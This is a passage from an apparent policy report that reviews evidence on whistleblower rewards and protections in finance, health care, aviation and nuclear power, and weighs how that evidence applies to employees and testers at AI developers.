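A reward might also weaken the motives of people who would have reported without one. Psychologists call this motivational crowding, and in the inequality R rises but V falls. An experiment described in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* found that financial incentives can discourage reporting in certain contexts, and ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) explains the theory behind it. A worker who comes to think of reporting as a way to earn money may stay silent when no money is available. This would matter for AI, because a reward paid out of penalties gives nothing to a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law.

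*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), an early version of an article published in 2020, reports more encouraging results. Butler and colleagues offered some participants money for reporting an employer who broke the law at the public's expense, and varied whether participants could expect others to approve or disapprove of them. Money significantly increased reporting without substantially weakening the motives connected with other people's judgment. The prospect of being judged lowered reporting in some conditions and raised it in others, so publicity is less dependable than money. But the experiments did not allow for false reports or retaliation, which are the main worries about rewards in practice.

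*Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) compared ways to encourage reporting in an experiment with students. Rewards, fines for staying silent, and even a simple instruction to report all increased reporting. Fines worked better than rewards, which lends some support to a duty to report for AI auditors, although auditors, unlike the students, could lose a client by reporting.

The best evidence of crowding out comes from outside the laboratory. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (2023), Fiorin asked about 2,000 staff of Afghanistan's education ministry to report absent colleagues. He told some that their reports might have consequences for those colleagues and promised others that the government would never see the reports. He also offered to pay some members of each group.

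| | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports could have consequences | 15% reported | 10% reported |
| Reports stayed with the researcher | 6% reported | 12% reported |

Payment doubled reporting when a report could harm nobody, but cut reporting by about a third when a report could harm someone. Many people seem to dislike taking money for getting a colleague into trouble. The unpaid staff also reported more often when their reports counted, as the inequality predicts when p rises.

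These results may differ because crowding out depends on whom the report harms. Butler and colleagues' participants reported a law-breaking superior, whereas Fiorin's reported colleagues who had missed work. An AI worker who reports an executive for a false safety summary is closer to Butler's participants, and one who names the junior engineer who deleted the questions is closer to Fiorin's. A reward programme could reduce crowding out by directing penalties at the company. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the theory and evidence, also concludes that rewards strengthen the incentive to report but may have unwanted side effects.

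Companies often object that rewards from a regulator will draw reports away from their internal channels. Iwasaki (2025) gives two reasons why employees may still report internally first. Regulators usually require stronger evidence than compliance departments do, and it takes time to collect. Many employees also care about more than money, and may prefer to report internally if the damage would grow while they gather proof. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, a 2025 survey using hypothetical scenarios, found that people who care about others' welfare respond to rewards for external reports but remain willing to report internally. Iwasaki's point about evidence applies less to AI testers, who may already have the decisive logs when they notice a problem.

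Rewards could also affect whom companies hire. The theoretical model in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) shows that some reward schemes make employers reluctant to hire workers who might later claim a reward. An AI developer could respond by employing fewer safety testers, leaving fewer people to notice dangers.

Money and protection also achieve less if wrongdoers go unpunished. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which misconduct spread quickly when nobody used the reporting system. When punishment was severe and certain, people were willing to report and misconduct dropped substantially. An AI company that opens an anonymous channel and then overrules every report would do little to raise p, even if it promises not to retaliate.

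### What students and small stakes can show

*Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) compares the strengths and weaknesses of four ways to study whistleblowing: imagined scenarios, people's memories of real events, staged misconduct and economic games. Games such as the Hamburg experiment are good for studying how people react to one another. They can also separate effects that occur together in real companies, where a fall in reports might mean less misconduct or more fear.

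The sums in these experiments are tiny, however. In the Hamburg experiment, only three of the 30 rounds determined a student's pay, and an employee dismissed in one of those rounds lost a wage worth €2.67. A more productive employee who reported without protection had a 30% chance of losing the round's wage, so, counting the rounds that didn't affect pay, a report cost about eight cents on average. By comparison, the OpenAI researcher who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement in 2024 risked nearly $2 million.

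Students probably report more readily than employees because they have less at stake, so the 64% to 76% who reported real misconduct without protection are not a forecast for any company. It is harder to say how the effect of protection would differ at an AI company. It might be larger, because employees there have far more to protect, or smaller, because they may not trust a court to return their shares. More than a third of the more productive students stayed silent over a risk worth eight cents, so money was probably not their only reason. Employees also have to consider colleagues they have known for years and an industry with few employers, which students don't face in a 140-minute session.

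Rewards lose the most force when a worker holds a lot of equity. A worker with $2 million in shares and only a 10% chance of losing them has an expected loss of $200,000, more than double the $90,000 that the reward in the first example was worth to the tester. A reward would have to be very large to make up the difference, whereas a law that reliably protected the shares would remove the loss. Experiments with student subjects cannot test whether people would trust such a law when they had $2 million at stake.

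## What changes in the law did in finance and health care

When a new law or court ruling affects some workers and not others, economists can sometimes use the difference as a natural experiment to study what people do when their careers are at stake. Suppose one state bans retaliation against people who report safety problems and its neighbour does not. If yearly reports per 10,000 workers rise from 10 to 16 in the first state and from 10 to 12 in the second, the estimated effect of the law is 6 − 2, or 4 reports per 10,000 workers. This assumes that the rate would have risen by 2 in both states without the law, which may be false if the first state passed its law after a scandal that had already made workers more willing to speak up, or if it hired more inspectors in the same year. If large companies adopt the new rules in both states, the estimate will be too low.

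People who cite such studies often confuse three effects. A law may bring in more reports, help regulators punish wrongdoing, or deter companies from doing wrong. More reports do not guarantee the other two. In the Hamburg experiment, protection increased reports but did not improve enforcement or reduce misconduct.

### More reports

The best-known study of who exposes fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. An earlier version (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009) covers 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, taken from shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. It was employees in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

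Among the frauds Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 41% of those in health care and 14% of those in all other industries. They attribute the gap to financial rewards. The government pays for much of American health care, so an employee who reveals a fraud there can often sue under the False Claims Act and collect 15–30% of what the government recovers.

This comparison is between industries, not before and after a change in law, so something else about health care could explain the gap. Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees speak up more in regulated industries generally, or in industries with fewer layers of management. Neither explained the gap, but they could not rule out every other difference. For instance, many clerks and nurses handle false bills, while a few accountants can hide a false profit figure. The whole sample also contains only 27 frauds that employees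 exposed.

Sarbanes-Oxley protected whistleblowers but offered them no reward, so it allows a test of protection alone. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds before the law and 13% after it, and Dyck and colleagues saw no sign that protection had encouraged them. They suggest that keeping her job does little for an employee whose colleagues shun her, and nothing if the fraud bankrupts the company.

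However, the employees' share of exposed frauds is a poor measure of their willingness to report, because it also falls when others expose more. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, as new rules gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. Suppose employees expose 18 of 100 frauds and auditors expose 6. If auditors then expose 24 more that nobody would have caught before, employees still expose 18, but the total is now 124 and their share is less than 15%. Most of the fall could therefore have happened without any employee becoming less willing to report. The study gives little reason to think that Sarbanes-Oxley's protection worked, but it does not show that the protection failed.

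A cleaner study of rewards uses the False Claims Act itself. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, analysed 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. Federal appeals courts bind only the lower courts in their own region, and three of them made these lawsuits more profitable at different times:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, limited the government's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined.
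- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

After these rulings, the affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits than the comparison with other courts would predict, a modest increase of about seven a year for a court that had been receiving 100. Whistleblowers can sometimes choose where to sue, so the increase might have come from people moving their cases, but Dey and colleagues found no fall in lawsuits elsewhere. Their data exclude about 2,500 lawsuits from the same years that courts were still keeping secret.

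Another 2021 study, by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, found that workers filed more workplace safety complaints with OSHA after states raised unemployment benefits. This is closer to a test of protection than most studies in the field, because higher benefits don't reward reporting and only reduce what a worker loses if her employer retaliates by firing her. But they also help workers who lose their jobs for other reasons, and they provide cash, not a legal right that a worker would have to enforce in court. Safety complaints usually concern dangers to the workers themselves, so the result may not hold for people who report a danger to the public.

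### Better enforcement

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared federal actions against companies for misstating their finances, with and without a whistleblower. Regulators could demand documents and question staff in both groups of cases. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their staff paid higher penalties, guilty executives went to prison for longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner. The researchers identified whistleblowers partly from 934 retaliation complaints employees made to OSHA between 2002 and 2010.

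An earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), covered 1,133 actions between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. It estimated that a whistleblower added about $77 million to a company's penalties, $39 million to its employees' penalties and 22 months to prison sentences. It also found that the whole process took about ten months longer with a whistleblower. The two versions cover different years and measure time differently, and both findings on timing could be true, since a tip may let regulators start sooner but also give them more to investigate.

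These figures probably overstate what whistleblowers contribute. People may be more willing to report a huge fraud than a small one, and huge frauds bring larger penalties with or without a whistleblower. Call and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the length of the fraud, the number of senior executives involved and the fall in the share price when the news broke, but these measures don't capture everything an investigator knows about how serious a case is. The study also covered only cases that ended in enforcement, so its results leave out every whistleblower whom the authorities ignored. It was not designed to test any particular law or programme.

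Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards also affected enforcement. After the three rulings, the Justice Department investigated the average lawsuit for 36.5% longer, the share of lawsuits it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. They conclude that the extra lawsuits brought useful information, because investigators usually drop worthless claims quickly. That is plausible, but the 1994 ruling may have raised settlements directly, by making it easier for a whistleblower and a company to settle without the government. It may also have led the department to join more cases to police such deals, as Dey and colleagues point out. The results are stronger evidence that rewards did not flood the courts with bad claims than that they improved the average claim. Dyck and colleagues' data point the same way, since a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits in health care than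 elsewhere were dismissed or settled for under $3 million.

### Less wrongdoing

Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure, because nobody can count the frauds that regulators never discover. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, instead used the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is to have misstated them. The score reflects, among other things, how much reported profits depend on accounting estimates rather than cash, and whether the company is raising outside money.

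Dodd-Frank's whistleblower programme applied to all public companies at almost the same time in 2011, so Berger and Lee used state law to find a comparison group. Before 2011, 17 states and the District of Columbia had False Claims Acts that covered financial fraud. If one of their pension funds owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, the state was a victim, and an insider might earn a reward for reporting the fraud. Companies in those funds' portfolios had already faced something like Dodd-Frank's rewards, so Berger and Lee expected the new programme to affect them less than it affected other companies.

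The research covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12–22% more in the newly exposed companies than in the others, depending on the method. Audit fees did not change noticeably, which suggests that companies did not pay for the improvement through more expensive audits. Berger and Lee also found that the state laws reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5%, and by more where the laws offered whistleblowers more money. Lee had estimated a 7% reduction in a 2017 dissertation on state laws passed between 1987 and 2010.

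To illustrate the size of the effect, Berger and Lee start from an outside estimate that 11.2% of large public companies commit fraud. If Dodd-Frank cut that by 17%, the middle of their range, it would have prevented fraud at about 1.9% of such companies. This calculation assumes that real fraud falls in proportion to the F-score, which nobody can check directly. Managers who fear a tip might also make their accounts look more ordinary without committing less fraud. Companies in the comparison group were also subject to Dodd-Frank, so their estimate misses any effect the programme had equally on both groups.

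Dodd-Frank introduced rewards and stronger protection together, so the main result can't show which of them deterred fraud. The larger effect of the more generous state laws suggests that money mattered. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), a summary of research by Wiedman and Zhu, also reports deterrence but can't separate the two causes either.

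A complaint may also change the conduct of the company it concerns. Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017), compared companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation with similar companies that had received no such complaint. The companies with complaints misreported less afterwards and avoided tax less aggressively, for at least two years beyond the year of the complaint. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gives the number of companies as 317 in *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*.

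Wilde argues in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference* that a complaint leads managers to think the SEC may look at them more closely. They have reason to think so because OSHA must pass Sarbanes-Oxley complaints on to the SEC. But the timing of complaints isn't random, and if employees complain when accounting is most aggressive, it may become more normal in the next few years anyway. Auditors may also cause part of the change, since Lee and Qin found that audit fees rise after an outside complaint even when the complaint is baseless.

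The table sorts the results by effect. Few of them concern protection alone.

| Effect | Study | Result | Protection or reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reports | Dyck and colleagues, health care | Employees exposed 41% of frauds, against 14% elsewhere | Mostly reward |
| More reports | Dyck and colleagues, Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees' share of exposed frauds fell from 18% to 13% | Protection, mixed with other reforms |
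| More reports | Dey and colleagues | 6.9% more lawsuits | Reward |
| More reports | Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | More safety complaints after benefits rose | Lower cost of retaliation, no reward |
| Better enforcement | Call and colleagues | Higher penalties, longer sentences, quicker start | Neither: measures a whistleblower's involvement |
| Better enforcement | Dey and colleagues | More lawsuits joined by the government and settled | Reward |
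| Less wrongdoing | Berger and Lee | Probability of accounting fraud 12–22% lower | Both together |
| Less wrongdoing | Wilde | Less misreporting for at least two years | Neither: measures the effect of a complaint |

In their survey *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence on reward programmes "rather encouraging", which seems fair. The case for protection without rewards rests much more on the study of unemployment benefits and on reasoning about what people risk by reporting.

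The EU Whistleblower Directive could provide a better test, because it requires protection but not rewards, and member states implemented it at different times. Economists could compare reports in countries that passed their laws early with reports in countries that passed them late, though they would have to account for early countries that may also have had better courts or more willing regulators. The Directive's threshold of 50 workers could help answer a narrower question, the effect of requiring internal channels, because companies above and below it must not retaliate but only the larger ones must run a channel.

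### What became of the whistleblowers

Dyck and colleagues studied large frauds and could name 17 employees who had reported one. Of these, 14 said that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. About 5% of large companies change auditor in a normal year, but 14–15% do when someone other than the auditor exposes a fraud. Auditors who exposed the fraud themselves lost the client significantly more often than that, and they did not win enough new clients to make up for it. The company initiated 91% of those changes of auditor. This matters for an AI evaluator who gets most of her income from one developer.

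Dey and colleagues followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, many of them in less famous cases. According to the lawsuits, companies dismissed more than a third of the employees and harassed about 16%, and only 21% suffered no retaliation. Dey and colleagues also found professional profiles for 89 people. About half moved to an equal or better job, usually within a year, but 35% changed industry.

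Dey and colleagues matched each whistleblower with a person of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3–8.6% ($5,500 to $6,500) lower than that of their matches. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a yearly loss of $6,500 for more than 21 years. Dey and colleagues conclude that the programme compensates whistleblowers fairly well.

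However, the income figures were the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived, so a manager who lost half her salary but kept her house would seem to have lost nothing. The average reward also hides how uncertain a reward was. Fewer than 30% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so most whistleblowers bore the consequences of reporting and received nothing, and successful ones might wait years for their money.

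### Whether rewards draw reports away from companies

The Institute for Legal Reform, the legal-policy arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, complained in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) that the Act lets employees ignore their company's reporting rules and works against its compliance programme. It proposed capping the reward at 10% for anyone who sues without first reporting internally. If a company repaid the government $10 million, a whistleblower who could normally expect 20% would lose $1 million under the cap.

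Some evidence supports the complaint. In an earlier draft of their study, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only half of the whistleblowers had raised the matter internally before suing. In theory, rewards can also make managers less open. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward is too large, the manager keeps quiet and the defect remains.

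A low rate of internal reporting does not prove that rewards caused it. If rewards were the cause, the rate should fall when they increase, but the 2021 study by Dey and colleagues found no such fall after the three rulings. The 2019 draft offers another explanation. Employees were less likely to report internally at poorly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Even when employees did report internally, the lawsuits mention an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. These findings are consistent with Iwasaki's argument that employees may prefer to report internally first.

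The study includes only people who eventually sued, so it leaves out workers whose companies solved the problem. It also counts someone as an internal reporter even if the promise of money led her to tell a lawyer a day after telling her manager, which gave the company no real chance to fix the problem. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that rewards cause workers to abandon internal channels in large numbers, but it can't show that rewards have no effect on internal reporting.

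Rules on protection may affect whether employees go first to their company or to a regulator more than money does. Tips to the SEC rose in the months after *Digital Realty* denied Dodd-Frank's protection to people who report only internally, according to the SEC's *2018 Annual Report Whistleblower Program* (2018). Tips had been growing for years, so the ruling may not have been the cause. Still, it gave employees who were about to speak to a manager a reason to write to the SEC first. A legislature that wants companies to hear about problems early should protect internal reports before it considers the size of rewards. A penalty for bypassing the company would be risky in the tester's case, because telling her managers might give somebody time to delete the remaining logs.

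### How far this applies to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is Dyck and colleagues' estimate that a person with inside information was about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than one who relied on public information. An AI developer's outside critics usually know less than a company's outside investors, who receive audited accounts. Staff who run tests at AI developers are therefore likely to matter at least as much as employees do in finance.

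Rewards are harder to transfer to AI. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the sanction, as financial regulators do. That works in finance because penalties can be very large. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, successful whistleblowers under the False Claims Act collected an average of $46.7 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, and a 30% share of that, $300,000, would replace less than half the value of the tester's unvested shares. The penalty would also do little to deter her employer, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue.

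The False Claims Act sets damages at three times the government's loss, but many of the harms that AI staff worry about cause no financial loss before they happen. If a developer releases a model that could help to make a biological weapon, nobody has lost money until someone misuses it. If the company had used the false test result to sell the model to a federal agency for $20 million, and a court treated the whole price as the loss, damages could reach $60 million and the tester's share $9–18 million. If the company had sold the same model only to private customers, she would get nothing under the Act. Her reward would depend on who bought the model, not on how dangerous it was. A fixed payment for any report that a regulator confirms would avoid this, though the state would have to fund it itself.

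Delay also matters more with AI than with fraud. Lawsuits under the False Claims Act typically stay secret for about two years while the government investigates, and larger rewards have lengthened investigations. The government can still recover its money after that wait, but a dangerous model can do its harm in the meantime, and the developer may have replaced it before the case ends. An AI regulator would therefore gain more from the quicker start that Call and colleagues found than from higher penalties.

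If Wilde's explanation is right, his result may be the most useful for AI, because it depends on managers' fear of being watched rather than the size of a fine. But it also depends on a regulator learning of the complaint, which S. 1792 would not ensure, so a developer might have less reason to change its conduct than a public company did under Sarbanes-Oxley.

It will also be hard to tell whether AI whistleblower laws work. Berger and Lee had data on more than 1,800 companies and a common accounting measure, the F-score. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and safety tests have no equivalent measure. The timing of new laws can make their effects even harder to identify. In the EU, protection for reports under the AI Act began on the same day as the Commission's power to fine model providers. If more workers contact the AI Office after that day, nobody will be able to tell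 from the timing whether they felt safer or expected the office to act.

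## What agency records, court records and surveys show in other industries

An AI regulator will count tips and complaints from its first day, years before anyone can use a natural experiment to study its work. Agencies in other industries have kept such counts for decades. The counts are easy to misread because they leave out people who never came forward, and because an agency can decide a complaint wrongly.

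### Retaliation complaints to the Labor Department

OSHA investigates retaliation complaints for the Labor Department under 25 federal laws, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. One of them is the aviation law whose procedure S. 1792 borrows. The table totals OSHA's figures for investigators' decisions from October 2017 to September 2023. These are still the newest figures broken down by law, since the official dataset entry, which OSHA updated in March 2026, links to them.

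| Law | Complaints decided | Found to have merit | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to federal court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | 12,957 | 0.8% | 27% | 54% | 19% | None |
| Trucking | 1,946 | 1.4% | 22% | 63% | 10% | 3% |
| Railways | 1,318 | 1.5% | 13% | 68% | 9% | 9% |
| Company fraud (Sarbanes-Oxley) | 803 | 1.1% | 19% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| Aviation | 484 | 2.7% | 17% | 68% | 12% | None |
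| Nuclear power | 159 | 1.3% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 4% |
| All 25 laws | 19,003 | 1.1% | 24% | 57% | 16% | 2% |

OSHA ruled for the worker in 203 of the 19,003 complaints, and more than 20 times as many ended in settlement. If a settlement counts as a success, about a quarter of workers succeeded.

A stronger law does not seem to bring a higher success rate. The aviation and railway laws use the contributing-factor test. The general workplace safety law uses the stricter but-for test, gives workers only 30 days to file, and does not let them sue on their own if OSHA rejects their case. Yet 27% of workplace safety complaints succeeded, against 19% in aviation and 14% on the railways.

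### What a low success rate can mean

Suppose three countries each receive 100 retaliation complaints a year, and 20 succeed in each. All three have a success rate of 20%, but given the invented figures in the table, that rate means something different in each country.

| Country | Workers really punished | Settled before complaining | Complaints | Successes | Punished workers who got something |
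|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak claims | 25 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| Weak law | 100 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Early settlements | 180 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 56% |

In the country with weak claims, 75 of the complaints come from people whose employers had not retaliated, and the law works well for the rest. In the country with early settlements, companies settle with the workers who have the best evidence, which leaves the agency with the harder cases. George Priest and Benjamin Klein made a general version of this argument in 1984. The two sides of a dispute tend to settle clear cases and fight over doubtful ones, so the share that claimants win is a poor measure of how well the law works.

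This may explain the aviation and railway figures. Workers in both industries often belong to unions, which can win a worker's job back through a grievance before anyone files a complaint with OSHA. But weak investigations, like those the department's inspector general criticised in 2010, also lead OSHA to dismiss complaints. An outside review of a random sample of dismissed complaints would show how many deserved to succeed. Without such a review, nobody can tell which of the three countries the United States resembles.

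OSHA counts every settlement as a positive outcome, whatever the amount, so the settlements are also less of a success than they look. Suppose the tester has lost $300,000 in pay and $700,000 in shares, and her lawyer gives her a 30% chance of winning it all at a hearing. If the company offers $250,000, she may well accept. OSHA would record a positive outcome, although she had recovered only a quarter of her loss and nobody had ruled on whether the company punished her for her report.

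Delay makes low settlement offers more tempting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Labor Department's judges took about nine months on average to complete an appeal in fiscal year 2007. The board that reviews their decisions took from 30 days to more than five years. John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing, complained to OSHA in January 2017. OSHA rejected his complaint and he appealed. His hearing was about three months away when he died in March 2024.

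S. 1792 would let a worker leave this queue and go to federal court after 180 days. The table suggests that workers would use this right, since 11% of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and 9% of railway complaints moved to court this way. The aviation law doesn't allow it. OSHA's limited staff makes the option more valuable. Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency asked for 114 whistleblower staff for fiscal 2026 and expected them to complete 2,574 cases, about 23 each. A note on JD Supra describes a proposal for 2027 that would leave 76 of those staff at OSHA to handle workplace safety complaints. Complaints under the other laws would apparently go to a different office in the department. If Congress passed S. 1792, that office might be new to the work when the first AI complaints arrived.

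*Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021), a study by the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, examined whistleblower lawsuits around the world. Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, summarises the findings for 38 countries. By 2021, 48 countries had a national whistleblower law, compared with none in 1978, but rights that looked impressive on paper often gave people little protection. The Dissenter's *Throughout The World, Very Few 'Legally Successful' Whistleblowers Are Made Whole* reports that the study linked a low success rate to "blind spots" in the laws. In the United States, these include the lack of protection against retaliation outside the workplace. An AI developer that sued a tester over trade secrets might be retaliating in this way.

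The Government Accountability Project represents whistleblowers, so it knows the cases well but is not impartial. A study of lawsuits leaves out most settlements, which weakens any argument based on the low success rate. The finding that few winners recover what they lost is more robust, because winners have proven their claims, so weak claims can't explain it.

### Tips to the SEC

The latest figures for the SEC's reward programme cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The table combines the SEC's figures with those in the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

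| Fiscal year | Tips | People who received awards | Total awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | 348 |

In 2026 the SEC made one award for every 400 tips, but this ratio does not measure how many tips were useful. The SEC pays only when a case brings penalties of more than $1 million, so a tip that leads to a $900,000 fine earns nothing. Cases and award claims also take years, so most of the people paid in 2026 had sent their tips long before.

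The number of tips is also misleading. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), two people sent about 12,000 of that year's tips and over 14,000 of the previous year's. Excluding theirs, tips rose by more than a third, from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, while the total rose only 8%. An AI office could also receive thousands of messages from a handful of people, so it should publish the number of people who report as well as the number of reports.

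People who claim an award have better odds. In 2025 the SEC paid 48 people and turned down 275, so about 15% of claimants succeeded. Many of those it refused had supplied information that its investigators never used in the case. It reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, four because the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it, and none because the whistleblower had interfered with a company's internal reporting system. One whistleblower had identified key witnesses and saved investigators considerable time but received no money at first, because the SEC had not yet collected any of the penalty.

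A reward programme also depends on how many cases its agency brings. Between 2023 and 2026, tips to the SEC rose by 44% while its enforcement actions fell by 56%. The money it won in cases also fell steeply in 2026, so awards may drop again in a few years, when those cases reach the claims stage. Smoak (2026) thinks that the SEC has become less generous with awards but still strongly supports the programme (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers, who would like larger awards. If a future government lost interest in penalising AI developers, a reward linked to penalties would shrink even if the whistleblower law stayed the same.

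The work of sorting tips is also growing. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to whistleblowers' lawyers, AI is causing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually lead to "compelling" cases. Tips may therefore increase even if wrongdoing and the number of insiders willing to speak do not.

### Nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear plants and airlines resemble AI developers more than banks do, because their workers report dangers that may not yet have harmed anybody. The next table gives the number of retaliation complaints OSHA received. The figures for the first two years come from OSHA's *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21*.

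| Fiscal year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 96 | 106 | 88 | 80 | 67 | 57 | 61 | 64 |
| Nuclear power | 45 | 53 | 31 | 25 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| All laws | 3,355 | 3,303 | 3,007 | 3,091 | 3,448 | 2,556 | 2,815 | 3,243 |

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Aviation complaints declined in fiscal 2019, which includes both crashes, and in each of the next two years. They fell in fiscal 2021 even though Congress expressly extended the aviation law in December 2020 to people who work for aircraft manufacturers. The pandemic had cut airline staff by then, and complaints under all laws fell by 26%, compared with 15% in aviation. The crashes and the wider law may have encouraged some people to complain, but any effect was too small to show in the totals.

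Reports about aircraft can rise while complaints about retaliation stay flat. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA received 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing in 2023 and more than 100 in the first half of 2024. Reports more likely rose because the accident convinced workers that the FAA would now act than because Boeing's factories had become ten times more dangerous.

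Nuclear complaints fell by three quarters between 2017 and 2023, a drop that is harder to explain because the number of operating reactors fell only from 99 to 93. Companies may have treated workers better, or workers may have become more afraid to complain. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, also offers mediation to workers who allege retaliation before it opens an investigation, and workers who settle there have no reason to pursue a complaint at the Labor Department.

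The NRC receives several hundred safety concerns a year, which it calls allegations, and learns more from them than it could from so few retaliation complaints. It looks at where they come from, because if many workers at one plant go to the NRC instead of their managers, they may not trust the plant's internal channel. In 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained of harassment, the NRC ordered the plant's owner to bring in an independent organisation to oversee how the owner handled workers' concerns. In 2016 the NRC wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety issues.

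An AI regulator could do the same with the anonymous channels that SB 53 requires. Suppose two developers of similar size disclose their totals for a year, one with 40 reports and the other with none. The second may have no problems, but the regulator should first ask whether its staff know about the channel and trust it.

### Confidential reporting to NASA

Aviation also protects reporters by having them report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences.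 NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA reports with their names on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call the sender for details before they return the strip and remove anything else that could identify her. They warn airlines and the FAA about urgent hazards and put a selection of reports in a public database. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to accident investigators or the Justice Department without keeping them confidential. The FAA's rules forbid it to use any other report sent to NASA in a case against the sender.

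The reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA discovers a violation by other means, it will not suspend her licence or fine her as long as she reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not reflect a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found her in violation during the previous five years. It can still record that she broke the rule.

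NASA received about 100,000 reports a year in the late 2010s, compared with the 57 to 106 aviation retaliation complaints OSHA received each year. The two numbers measure different behaviour, since most NASA reports describe errors or hazards in routine flying and relatively few accuse an employer of wrongdoing. The reports can't measure how common a hazard is, because people who fear a penalty have the most reason to file, but they can still provide an early warning. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, an airline captain sent NASA a report that strongly criticised the flight manual's account of the aircraft's systems. The aircraft kept flying until after the second crash, so a confidential channel helps only if somebody with the power to act reads the reports and believes them.

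This system would suit an engineer at an AI company who gave a test model internet access by mistake. She could describe the mistake within ten days so that other developers could check their own settings. AI engineers have no licences to lose, so the immunity would have to protect her from dismissal or spare the company a penalty for an honest error. The tester would gain much less, because somebody probably deleted the 40 questions on purpose. A pilot dismissed by her airline also gets no remedy from NASA's system and would still need the aviation law and OSHA.

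### Employees' answers to surveys

Agencies hear only from people who contact them, but surveys can also reach people who stayed silent or told only a manager. One of the best-known surveys is by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American professional association. Its 2021 edition covered employees in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom, China, India and Russia, according to ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers.

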